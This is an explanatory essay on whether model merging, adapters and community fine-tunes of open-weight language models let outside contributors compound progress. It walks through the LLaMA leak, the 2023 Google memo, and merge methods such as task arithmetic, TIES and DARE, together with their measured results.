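# Model merging, adapters and community fine-tunes: do shared parts speed up open AI?

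## What are the shared parts, and what would it mean for their gains to compound?

Model merging, adapters and community fine-tunes are ways of making a new AI model out of existing ones instead of training it from scratch. Academics, hobbyists and companies use them mostly on language models that a large developer has released for download, and they post the results for others to modify further. Since early 2023, people in the field have argued over whether many small contributors who build on each other's work can advance AI faster than any one company with a large budget.

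A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of such models, uses the term the same way. The term covers only the weights, so the developer may keep the training data private. With a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, users send their text to the company's servers and don't receive the weights.

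Training has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of what comes next. LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that pre-training the largest version, with 65 billion weights, took 2,048 high-end processors about 21 days, or just over a million processor-hours. The smallest, with 7 billion weights, took about 82,000 processor-hours.

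Post-training is any training that comes afterwards, and it can be very cheap by comparison. The same team briefly trained the 65-billion-parameter model on written instructions, which raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%. The best model in their comparison, from OpenAI, scored 77.4%. A model made by training an existing one further is called a fine-tune, and the existing one is its base model.

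Post-training matters more now than it did then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though more computing power for pre-training still helps. This is encouraging for outsiders, because they can afford some post-training but hardly any can afford to pre-train a competitive model.

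The shared parts fall into four kinds. A merge combines the weights of several models into one model by arithmetic, such as averaging, usually with no further training. An adapter is a small set of added weights that someone trains while the base model stays fixed, then shares as a separate file. Distilled data are answers from a stronger model that people collect to train a weaker one. Tools include programs for running and training models, and libraries of instructions and code that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) can load when needed.

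### From Raffel's proposal to the LLaMA leak

The hope that such parts could add up to something large predates the models that made it famous. In *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, published in December 2021, the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel complained that his field treated pretrained models, its most useful objects, as finished goods (Raffel, 2021). He pointed out that small teams inside rich corporations had made most of the popular ones, and that nobody updated a model after its release. Users kept it until a better one came along. He contrasted this with the programming language Python, which has received thousands of bug fixes since its first version, most of them from a loose community of developers.

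Raffel proposed copying the methods of open-source software. Programmers improve a shared program through patches, so models would need patches small enough to send around. His group had shown that changing as few as 0.5% of a model's weights could do about as well as changing all of them. Programmers also merge patches that two people wrote at the same time. The obvious equivalent for models was to average the changes, though he warned that this can make a model worse when the contributors have trained on different sorts of data. Finally, programmers test a patch before they accept it. The usual way to test a pretrained model was to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks, which might take too much computation to repeat for every proposed change. A shorter version of the essay in *Communications of the ACM*, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, adds a harder problem, which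 is that testers have to decide whether a model is acceptable rather than whether code is correct.

Raffel also gives a hypothetical example. A university with little computing power releases a language model, CLAMP 1.0.0. Two other institutions train it further in parallel, and the maintainers merge their work into version 1.0.1. Somebody proposes a way to shrink the model, but the maintainers reject it because the smaller version does worse on a test of English by non-native speakers. Students add new languages for version 1.1.0. A few years later, researchers find a much better architecture, a charity pays for the computing, and the maintainers train a completely new model as version 2.0.0.

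Even in the hopeful version, the biggest improvement comes from the last step, a new pre-training run funded by a donor, and the patches made for the old weights can't be applied to the new ones.

Parts of the proposal soon became working software. *Git-Theta* (2023), for example, extends Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, to track and merge changes to models. But open developers still lacked a good base model. *AI's Linux Moment* (January 2023), a blog post from the Stanford laboratory Hazy Research, predicted an age of open models like that of the Linux operating system, and called this a "wildly optimistic take". Open language models already existed, but Touvron and colleagues judged none of them competitive with the better closed systems.

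LLaMA changed this, partly by accident. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers and government organisations (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.*). On 3 March, a week after the company began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The licence still ruled out commercial use, but anyone could now download the model.

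Development then moved quickly, and Willison (2023) recorded it almost day by day in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that stores each weight in four bits, which shrinks the 7-billion-parameter version to 4 gigabytes. Willison had the model running on his laptop that night. By 13 March other people had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, at ten seconds per token (a word or part of one), and on a phone at 26 seconds. Stanford released Alpaca, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 13 March, and a stronger chatbot, Vicuna, came out before the end of the month.

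### The memo of May 2023

A few weeks later Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer at Google, wrote a document about what he thought all this meant for the company. *'We have no secret sauce'* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023) reports that he posted it on an internal system in early April and that colleagues shared it thousands of times. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the full text on 4 May. In *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) introduced it by saying that they and the other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race* also cautioned that it was probably one person's opinion. Despite these reservations, the document became the standard statement of the case.

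A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, stores a change to a model in compressed form. According to Sernau, this makes the update up to several thousand times smaller, and an adapter for a popular model size costs about $100 and takes less than a day to train. Almost anyone with an idea could therefore try it and share the result.

Next, the updates stack, so one contributor can teach the model to follow instructions and others can add dialogue, reasoning or tool use on top. Each adapter is "low rank", which means it can change the weights in only a few independent directions. The sum of many adapters does not have that limit, so in his view a long series of small changes could amount to a full retraining.

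Because improvements arrive days apart instead of months apart, he expected the combined gains from these fine-tunes to outweigh the disadvantage of starting from a small model. He concluded that very large models are a handicap, because their owners iterate slowly and, each time they train a new one from scratch, throw away the old pre-training along with every improvement people have built on it. He thought Google should work with small models, publish some weights and learn from people outside the company.

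His precedent was Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights. Many developers had built interfaces, marketplaces and add-ons for it, and he believed that this had made OpenAI's closed image generator, DALL-E, increasingly irrelevant. He left open whether language models would follow the same course.

All of this was a forecast based on about six weeks of events. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, describes its most striking evidence, a chart that scored LLaMA at 68, Alpaca at 76 and Vicuna at 92 against ChatGPT's 100, with three weeks between LLaMA and Vicuna. The scores came from another language model, GPT-4, and Sernau himself called the method suspect. More than three years later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that advanced open-weight models are still several months behind the closed frontier.

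Two steps in this argument look weak even without hindsight. First, the point about rank is correct algebra, but it concerns which changes a stack of adapters can express and gives no reason to think the stacked model will be better. Two adapters that each help on their own may interfere with each other, as Raffel had already warned about averaging. Second, every one of those $100 projects on top of LLaMA began with weights that had taken Meta up to a million processor-hours to train. Sernau saw part of this, since he named Meta as the one clear winner for getting so much free labour. But a community that depends on someone else's base model cannot treat large training runs as a handicap, because it needs someone to keep paying for them.

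### Accumulating, saturating and compounding

"Stackable" is a loose word, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on what it means. Let C(t) be the capability of the community's best model after t rounds of work, and g(t) the gain that the next round brings:

C(t+1) = C(t) + g(t)

Everything turns on how g behaves. Gains accumulate if each round adds to the last, and the plainest case is a constant g. They saturate if the additions shrink towards nothing. They compound if each gain makes the next one larger, as when g is a fixed share of the capability already reached. Take a starting score of 100 and a first gain of 10 in all three cases:

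| Rounds | Saturating (each gain is half the last) | Accumulating (10 a round) | Compounding (10% a round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 133.1 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 161.1 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 259.4 |

In the saturating case, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, each half the one before. Their sum always stays below 10 / (1 − ½) = 20, so a score that starts at 100 never passes 120. In the compounding case, the score after t rounds is 100 × 1.1^t, or about 259 after ten rounds.

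(A shrinking series need not have a ceiling. Gains of 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on will eventually pass any score one cares to name. They need more than twelve thousand rounds to add the first hundred points, so for practical purposes this is saturation too.)

After one round the three columns are identical, and after two rounds accumulation and compounding differ by one point. No realistic test of a language model is precise enough to tell them apart that early. A few weeks of results could therefore fit any of the three, which is a good reason to discount the excitement of spring 2023.

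Speed also matters less than the memo assumed. Suppose the community and a company both start at 100 points. The community completes a round every week, gaining 10 points in the first and half as much in each round after that, while the company releases one model a year that adds 30 points. After three weeks the community is at 117.5 and the company is still at 100. At the end of the year the community is just under 120 and the company is at 130. Had the community kept gaining 10 points a week, it would be at 620. Fast iteration wins if the gains continue, but if they saturate, the community only reaches its ceiling sooner.

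Strictly speaking, Sernau's argument needs only that gains accumulate fast enough. For gains to compound, each improvement must also make later ones larger. This could happen if a better model writes better training data for its successor, or if a better tool makes later experiments cheaper. Whether these mechanisms work, and for how many rounds, is an empirical question.

The equation leaves out two things. First, most test scores are percentages and stop at 100, so even compounding progress will eventually flatten on any single test, and tracking it further requires harder tests or measures with no maximum. Second, base models get replaced. When a much stronger one appears, C jumps, and the old gains matter only if people can carry them over to the new weights.

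### Three claims that need different evidence

The memo doesn't clearly separate three claims, and neither does much of the later debate. The first is that outsiders can improve a model, and cheap fine-tunes of LLaMA are evidence for it. The second is that outsiders can spread a capability that already exists, which matching ChatGPT would show. The third, that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI, is about the frontier, the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. The first two claims are more modest, and either could be true even if the third is false.

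The easiest claim to check is that the community improves a given model. One can test the base model and its descendant on the same questions, ideally new ones that the descendant's maker could not have trained on. The comparison should also include the original developer's post-trained version, because a raw pretrained model is easy to beat. Meta's own brief instruction training raised LLaMA's score by 5.5 points.

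The spread of existing capability can be measured by how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one (the lag) and by the price of the cheapest machine that can run it. For example, Touvron and colleagues reported that their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size, and llama.cpp let anyone with a decent MacBook run it. Many more people could now use such a model. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, so running a model of that level on a laptop did not advance the frontier.

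To show that the community raises the frontier faster than any one developer, a model descended from community work would have to beat the best closed model of its day on tests that neither side had trained for, and this would have to happen again over several generations. Short of that, a lag that keeps shrinking would at least show that open models are improving faster than the leader. A constant lag would show only that they are improving at the same rate.

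The gain would also have to come from the shared parts. *Beyond the Binary* describes how a 2025 update brought R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, back close to the best closed models. Results like this are evidence of progress in open-weight models, but they are evidence of progress by the community only to the extent that merges, adapters, distilled data or shared tools produced them. A company that trains a large model and then publishes it has made its progress in much the same way as its closed rivals.

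## How can the weights of two models be merged?

Merging takes less compute than any other kind of recombination because it needs no training and often not even a graphics processor. If recombination alone can produce progress, that progress should be easiest to see in merging.

It is a little surprising that merging ever succeeds, because a language model's weights work together, and averaging two good sets of weights isn't guaranteed to produce another good set. Whether it does depends mostly on where the two models came from.

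### Why the midpoint is sometimes a good model

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are. One can picture each possible setting of the weights as a place on a map, with the loss as its altitude. Training goes downhill and ends in a low region, which researchers call a basin. Mixing models A and B means picking a point on the straight line between them:

W(α) = (1 − α) W_A + α W_B, with α between 0 and 1

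Setting α to ½ gives the plain average. If the loss stays low along the whole line, every mixture is a working model, and researchers call the parents "linearly mode connected". If the loss rises between the parents, the average may be useless. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, measure this rise as the "loss barrier", which is the highest loss on the line minus the loss of the worse parent.

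Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, looked for such barriers in image classifiers. They fine-tuned a model pretrained on ordinary photographs twice on the same new task, such as reading chest X-rays or recognising clip art, and tested mixtures along the line between the two resulting models. They found no barrier between the fine-tuned models, but a clear one between two models trained on the new task from random weights, even when both runs began from the same random weights. The fine-tuned models also ended up closer together. On clip art, they were 178 units apart in weight space, compared with 822 for the two models trained from scratch.

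So the shared starting point has to be a trained model. Pre-training has already settled which basin the model is in, and fine-tuning usually moves it only a short way within that basin. A short distance between the parents also limits how much averaging can raise the loss. By Song and Zheng's bound, the averaged model's loss can exceed the mean loss of its parents by at most (L/8) × ‖W_A − W_B‖², where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the parents cuts this maximum increase to a quarter.

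Another problem is that separately trained models have their internal units in different orders. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two internal units. In model A, unit 1 carries x₁, unit 2 carries x₂, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Model B has the same units in the opposite order, so its output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both models compute x₁ − x₂. But if we average their weights, each output weight becomes (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and the merged model always returns zero.

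Reordering units in this way never changes what a network computes. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible orders at 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a standard image model. The paper introduces algorithms that rearrange one model's units to match the other's before averaging. This removed the barrier between two independently trained networks on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, but only lowered it on the much larger ImageNet. Aligning many models at once is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the original method matches each model to the average of the others, which may not lie in any basin.

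Fine-tunes of one base model mostly avoid all this, because they inherit the order of their units from the base.

### Model soups and task arithmetic

The simplest method is to average the weights of all the models. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, tried this on 72 fine-tunes of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI. All 72 were trained on ImageNet, with different settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step). The best single model, which a developer would normally keep while discarding the rest, scored 80.38%. The average of all 72, called the "uniform soup", scored slightly lower, at 79.97%.

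Their "greedy soup" did better. It works like this:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on a held-out set of images.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Try adding the next model to the average, and keep it only if held-out accuracy does not fall.
4. Repeat until the list runs out.

The greedy soup scored 81.03% on ImageNet. On five test sets with less familiar pictures, such as sketches, it beat the best single model by a wider margin, scoring 50.75% against 47.83%. Running all 72 models and averaging their outputs gave 81.19% on ImageNet, but took 72 times as much computation as running the soup, which needs no more than a single model.

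All the ingredients of a soup have learned the same task. To combine different skills, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, proposed working with changes instead of whole models. The task vector of fine-tune i is ΔW_i = W_i − W₀, its weights minus those of the base model. In the notation of Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, the merged model is

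W = W₀ + λ Σ α_i ΔW_i

where α_i sets how much of each fine-tune goes in and λ scales the total. Plain averaging of n models is the special case in which every α_i is 1 and λ is 1/n.

The coefficients can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. To test addition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of eight image tasks, from traffic signs to satellite photographs. Merging two of these models kept 98.9% of their accuracy on average. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%.

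They noticed that the task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other and suspected that this keeps them from interfering with each other. A simpler explanation, that small changes to the weights have proportional effects on the output and so the effects add up, is at best incomplete. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested it by replacing CLIP models with linear approximations, and accuracy after addition dropped significantly.

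### How two fine-tunes interfere

An example with three weights shows what goes wrong. The base model is (1, 1, 1), fine-tune A has the task vector (0.4, 0, 0.2), and fine-tune B has the task vector (0, 0.6, −0.2).

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tune A | 1.4 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tune B | 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Task arithmetic (all coefficients 1) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

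The plain average halves A's change to weight 1, even though B left that weight unchanged. Adding both task vectors at full strength restores the full change. In both merges, weight 3 returns to its base value because A raised it by exactly as much as B lowered it. Increasing λ doesn't help, because the two changes still sum to zero. Adding B's task vector at half strength gives (1.4, 1.3, 1.1), which keeps half of A's change to weight 3 but loses half of B's change to weight 2.

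How much this cancellation harms the merged model depends on whether either skill relied on weight 3. If both did, the merge has damaged both. These two task vectors are 98 degrees apart, so task vectors can cancel completely at one weight even when they are nearly at right angles.

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified both problems in real models. Changes that matter to one fine-tune get diluted by small, unimportant changes in the others, and changes with opposite signs cancel. They also found that a fine-tune works about as well if one keeps only the largest 20% of its changes and resets the rest. Their method therefore has three steps:

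1. Trim each task vector, keeping only its largest changes (typically the top 20%).
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring zeros, then multiply by λ and add the result to the base model.

In the example, if we keep two changes from each model, the changes to weight 3 sum to zero, so neither sign wins and the weight stays at 1. If B's third change were −0.1 instead, the sum would be +0.1, the positive sign would win, and TIES with λ = 1 would give (1.4, 1.6, 1.2). Where the models' changes have opposite signs, TIES keeps only those with the winning sign, so here it keeps all of A's change to weight 3 and drops B's. Plain addition would have given 1.1 for that weight.

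This helps, but less than one might hope. Yadav and colleagues merged seven fine-tunes of T5-large, a Google language model, each trained on a different language task. The separate fine-tunes averaged 88.8%. The plain average scored 59.6%, task arithmetic 73.3% and TIES 76.9%, while one model trained on all seven tasks together reached 88.1%. In another experiment, with eleven tasks, they took the signs from a jointly trained model instead of letting the changes vote, and the merge rose from 66.4% to 72.0%, close to the joint model's 73.1%. So much of the loss came from picking the wrong winner. Unfortunately, anyone who has the jointly trained model to copy signs from has little need for the merge. (Results on small models may not transfer either: Hitit and colleagues found that TIES badly damaged newer language models that task arithmetic slightly improved.)

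### Dropping changes at random, and following the curve

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", looks too crude to work. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, delete each change in a task vector with probability p and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about nine changes in ten disappear and the rest become ten times larger. The expected value of each change stays where it was:

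p × 0 + (1 − p) × ΔW/(1 − p) = ΔW

Deleting 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the weight changes from fine-tuning had little effect on performance, and larger models tolerated more deletion. Each unit in a large model adds up thousands of terms, so the random errors from deletion largely average out.

DARE is based on the hypothesis that sparser task vectors would conflict less. In the example, after a 90% deletion, both changes to weight 3 survive only 1% of the time. Their sum still averages zero, because DARE preserves the expected value of each change. But DARE keeps only A's change at some of the conflicting weights and only B's at others, whereas plain addition would cancel the changes at all of them. People often apply DARE before task arithmetic or TIES.

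DARE works only when training has changed the weights very little. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually moved weights by less than 0.002, so the changes stay small even when DARE multiplies them by ten. Continued pre-training on a lot of new text moved weights by around 0.03, and DARE failed on those models.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, corrects something else. The average of two arrows that point in different directions is shorter than either. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is (0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71 instead of 1. SLERP moves along an arc instead of a straight line:

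W = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] W_A + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] W_B

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. Halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), SLERP gives (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1. For fine-tunes of one base model, the angle is small and SLERP gives almost the same result as averaging. Even models A and B above, which are much further apart than real fine-tunes, give (1.22, 1.33, 1.02) by SLERP and (1.2, 1.3, 1.0) by averaging. SLERP also doesn't restore the change that averaging cancelled.

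Most users never program these merging methods themselves. MergeKit, an open-source toolkit, contains all the popular ones, and *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) credits it with making language-model merging popular. It also offers "frankenmerging", which stacks layers from different models without changing their weights.

### What a merge needs, and what it costs

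All these methods except frankenmerging combine models weight by weight, so the parents need the same architecture. They usually also need the same base model, for the reasons above. Many models meet these requirements because people tend to fine-tune the same few popular models. In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues counted more than 3,000 descendants of one version of BERT, a Google language model, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The parents' weights also shouldn't have moved too far from the base model's. In both the soup and the task-arithmetic experiments, large learning rates made merges worse, even when the individual models were still fine.

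Whoever merges the models then has to choose the coefficients. Ilharco and colleagues picked theirs, λ, by testing on held-out data. Newer methods still need this kind of tuning. *SimMerge* (2026), for example, uses a variant of TIES with a threshold that has to be tuned on validation data.

Merging takes almost no computing, and it saves the computing that a joint training run would need. It also works without the parents' training data, which outsiders often don't have. But the parents themselves had to be trained. One model in Akiba and colleagues' experiment descends from an English model that was trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Japanese text, which they estimate took more than 10,000 processor-hours. Every candidate merge must also be tested, which takes a lot of computing when there are thousands of them.

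### Sakana's search for better recipes

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, thought that people were choosing recipes by intuition and that an evolutionary algorithm could do better. Such an algorithm generates a batch of settings, scores the merged models, and generates the next batch near the settings that scored best.

The main test was mathematics in Japanese. The parents were one Japanese language model, Shisa Gamma, and two English mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter model made by the French company Mistral. The test had 250 school word problems, and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The search used 1,069 other problems from the same collection. The first search tuned a combination of DARE and TIES over 1,000 trials. A second search could also pass the computation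 through layers from two different models, in whatever sequence scored best.

| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, untuned | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE with TIES, untuned | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tune on the 1,069 problems | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved merge of weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
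| Evolved merge of weights and layers | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The tuned weight merge beat its best parent by 22 percentage points. It also beat GPT-3.5, then a common commercial model (50.4%), but not GPT-4 (78.8%). Tuning made most of the difference, since the same three parents scored 4.4% when merged with TIES at settings from a popular guide. The last two rows differ by only eight problems out of 250, which could be chance. Two 13-billion-parameter parents scored 13.2% and 8.0%, and their evolved merges scored 31.2% and 34.0%.

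The search required over a million worked solutions, from a thousand trials on 1,069 problems each. The layer search required about 2.6 million, from 100 generations of 128 candidates tested on 200 problems each. Someone also had to choose suitable parent models. When the team added eight irrelevant models, such as German and biomedical ones, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 40.8%.

### Does a merge know anything its parents didn't?

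Combining the parents' existing skills could explain the jump from 30% to 52%, though Akiba and colleagues call it emergent because the merged model solved problems that all three parents failed. A model that has only Japanese or only arithmetic will fail problems that require both, so a successful merge should solve some that its parents could not. WizardMath scores 83.2% on the English version of this benchmark but 18.4% on the Japanese version, mostly because of trouble with the language and sometimes simply because it answered in English. The team found that many of the gains in the layer-merged models came from fixing these language failures.

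The small size of the search is further evidence that the merged model's mathematical ability came from its parents. For the 52% model, the algorithm set only six numbers, two for each parent. That is enough to select and balance existing skills, but too few to contain the rules of arithmetic.

Yu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the pretrained model already has, because it changes the weights so little and many of those changes can be removed. If they are right, the base model limits what any merge of its fine-tunes can do. I consider their claim only a plausible guess, since a small change in the weights can still make a large difference to what a model does.

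There are modest exceptions. The greedy soup scored 0.65 points higher than the best of its 72 ingredients on the task they had trained on. Sakana's merge scored 89.5 on a Japanese reading test, compared with 84.6 for its best parent. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment, the layer search skipped one layer of the mathematics model, and deleting that layer from the original model raised its score from 8% to 10%. Merging can average out errors or remove something harmful, but these gains are small compared with those from combining skills.

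Merging models that are themselves merges has limited benefit under task arithmetic. Suppose two people combine the same n fine-tunes with different coefficients, a_i and b_i, and a third person averages their results. The outcome is W₀ + Σ ½(a_i + b_i) ΔW_i, another mixture of the same n task vectors, which anyone could have made in one step. Repeated merging can therefore only get closer to the best mixture of the original fine-tunes, so the gains saturate. TIES and DARE allow more variety because they treat each weight separately, but they too use only the parents' changes.

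More progress therefore needs new fine-tunes, and merging may help indirectly by giving them a better starting point. Yadav and colleagues merged seven fine-tunes of BERT and trained the result further on an eighth task. When that task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the model scored 80.1%, compared with 66.4% when training started from plain BERT. Starting from the merged model raised the score by about six points on a second task and lowered it slightly on a third. These models are small and old, but if merging makes the next round of training more productive, gains could compound.

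## Do merged models outperform the models they are made from?

Sakana's researchers chose parents with complementary skills and then tried a thousand recipes. Most people who upload a fine-tune have no such plan. A loosely organised community can make progress by merging only if it benefits from combining whatever models are available. An obvious test is to download a batch of them, merge them, and compare the result with the parents and the base model.

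### Twelve fine-tunes off the shelf

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, did this for four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Meta had already trained both Llama models to follow instructions, so a Llama merge had to improve on Meta's own post-training.

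For each base model, the team took twelve fine-tunes from Hugging Face. One runs a smart home, one evaluates offers from the television show *Shark Tank*, and others specialise in finance, Italian or mathematical proof. The team merged all twelve, and also merged random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten, with 15 of each size. It then averaged each model's accuracy over sixteen benchmarks, mostly general tests of science, medicine, common sense and reasoning.

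Only 12 of the 48 fine-tunes beat their own base model, and the average fine-tune scored 1.11 percentage points lower. A random public fine-tune is therefore usually a slightly worse general model than its base. The 36 that didn't beat their base may still be useful for specialized tasks such as running a smart home, which none of the sixteen benchmarks tests.

The team compared six merging methods, including task arithmetic and TIES, which were described earlier. Model Stock picks a point between the base model and the average of the fine-tunes, closer to the base when the fine-tunes differ more from each other. The other three methods break each layer's changes into separate directions. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each fine-tune, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting amplifies the weak ones after another method has merged the models. The table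 gives the average change from the base model, in percentage points.

| Method | 2 parents | 6 parents | 12 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
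| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Merging twelve fine-tunes, most of them worse than the base model, produced a model about a point better than the base. The effect is real and surprising, but small. With six or more parents, every task-arithmetic merge beat its base model. These results are closer to four independent experiments, one per base model, than to dozens, because the merges share most of their parents. Any two selections of ten from the same twelve models, for example, have at least eight in common.

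Results from a single test can also be misleading. Iso-C was the worst method on average, yet it produced the largest gain on any one benchmark, a 13% improvement for the smaller Llama model on PROST.

### The winning method was plain averaging

The team left on a default MergeKit setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by their number, so the merged model is the plain average of the fine-tunes. The task vectors were mostly at right angles. If twelve such vectors all have length d, their sum has length d × √12 and their average has length d/√12, or about 0.29d, so the merged model stays much closer to the base model than a typical fine-tune does. When the team turned the setting off and added the task vectors at full strength, accuracy fell quickly as the scale increased.

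Scaling also explains a large change between two versions of the paper. In the first, from November 2025, Hitit and colleagues set the scaling factor for TIES, λ, to 1. They reported that TIES lost 4.32 points with twelve parents, and concluded that merging methods "mostly fail" on large language models. In the journal version they set λ to 0.1, and TIES gained 0.13 points. They softened their conclusion accordingly, saying that most methods bring no notable improvement when the parents are an arbitrary mixture.

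This shows that TIES need not wreck a model, but it gives little evidence that TIES is useful. Accuracy fell steadily as λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9, so the best setting was the one that changed the base model least. The team also chose λ using the same sixteen benchmarks, and that alone could explain a gain as small as 0.13.

Hitit and colleagues suspect that TIES performs worse because it prevents the fine-tunes' weight changes from cancelling out. Cancellation destroys skills when two fine-tunes have each learned something useful, but it protects the base model when a dozen unrelated fine-tunes have mostly drifted in arbitrary directions, because it removes the drift.

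It is less clear whether the merges beat their best parent. The paper reports that they did for three of the four base models, by 0.8 to 1.7 points when all twelve parents were merged. But the table behind this claim lists fine-tunes that outscored the supposed best parent: two of twelve for each Llama model, nine for the smaller Qwen model and eight for the larger. The reference models therefore can't have been the best parents, so only the comparison with the base model is reliable. For the larger Llama model, the merge scored 0.58 points below even this weaker reference.

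### What another parent adds

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the loss of a merged model depends on the size of the base model and the number of parents, k. There is a floor, which is lower for larger base models, plus an excess that shrinks roughly as 1/k:

loss ≈ floor + A/k

According to the paper, this holds for averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. Adding a second parent removes half of the excess, and four parents together remove three quarters. A thirteenth parent removes A/12 − A/13, which is less than 1% of the original excess.

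A 1/k decline in excess loss is plausible if each fine-tune's change combines a part common to all of them with a part of its own that points in a random direction. Averaging k fine-tunes keeps the shared part and largely cancels the random parts, leaving a remainder whose squared length falls as 1/k. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss also falls as 1/k.

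The task-arithmetic results above follow almost the same pattern, even though they measure accuracy instead of loss. The last row gives the values of the curve 1.15 − 2.26/k:

| Number of parents | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change (points) | −1.11 | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.74 | +0.87 | +0.93 | +1.02 |
| Curve | −1.11 | +0.02 | +0.59 | +0.77 | +0.87 | +0.92 | +0.96 |

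If the curve continues to hold, merging an unlimited number of similar fine-tunes would gain about 1.15 points, and merging twelve already achieves most of that. The exact limit is uncertain because the last measurement is slightly above the curve. But the gains are levelling off, and in the scaling law the way to lower the floor is to use a larger base model.

### Specialists trained for the purpose

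*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives merging a much fairer test. The researchers took four models with 2 to 9 billion weights from the Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 families. They used a pretrained version of each and a version trained to follow instructions, which made eight base models. From each base model they trained five specialists, in instruction following, mathematics, languages other than English, coding and safety (mainly refusing harmful requests). They then merged each set of five and tested the result on all five subjects.

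Their main measure is the merged model's score in each subject divided by the matching specialist's score, averaged over the five subjects. A result of 100% means the merged model matches its specialists on average.

| Base model | Plain average (%) | Worst method (%) | Best method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, pretrained | 66.4 | 61.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-trained | 89.9 | 84.3 | 91.6 |
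| Llama 3.2 3B, pretrained | 57.0 | 57.0 | 80.7 |
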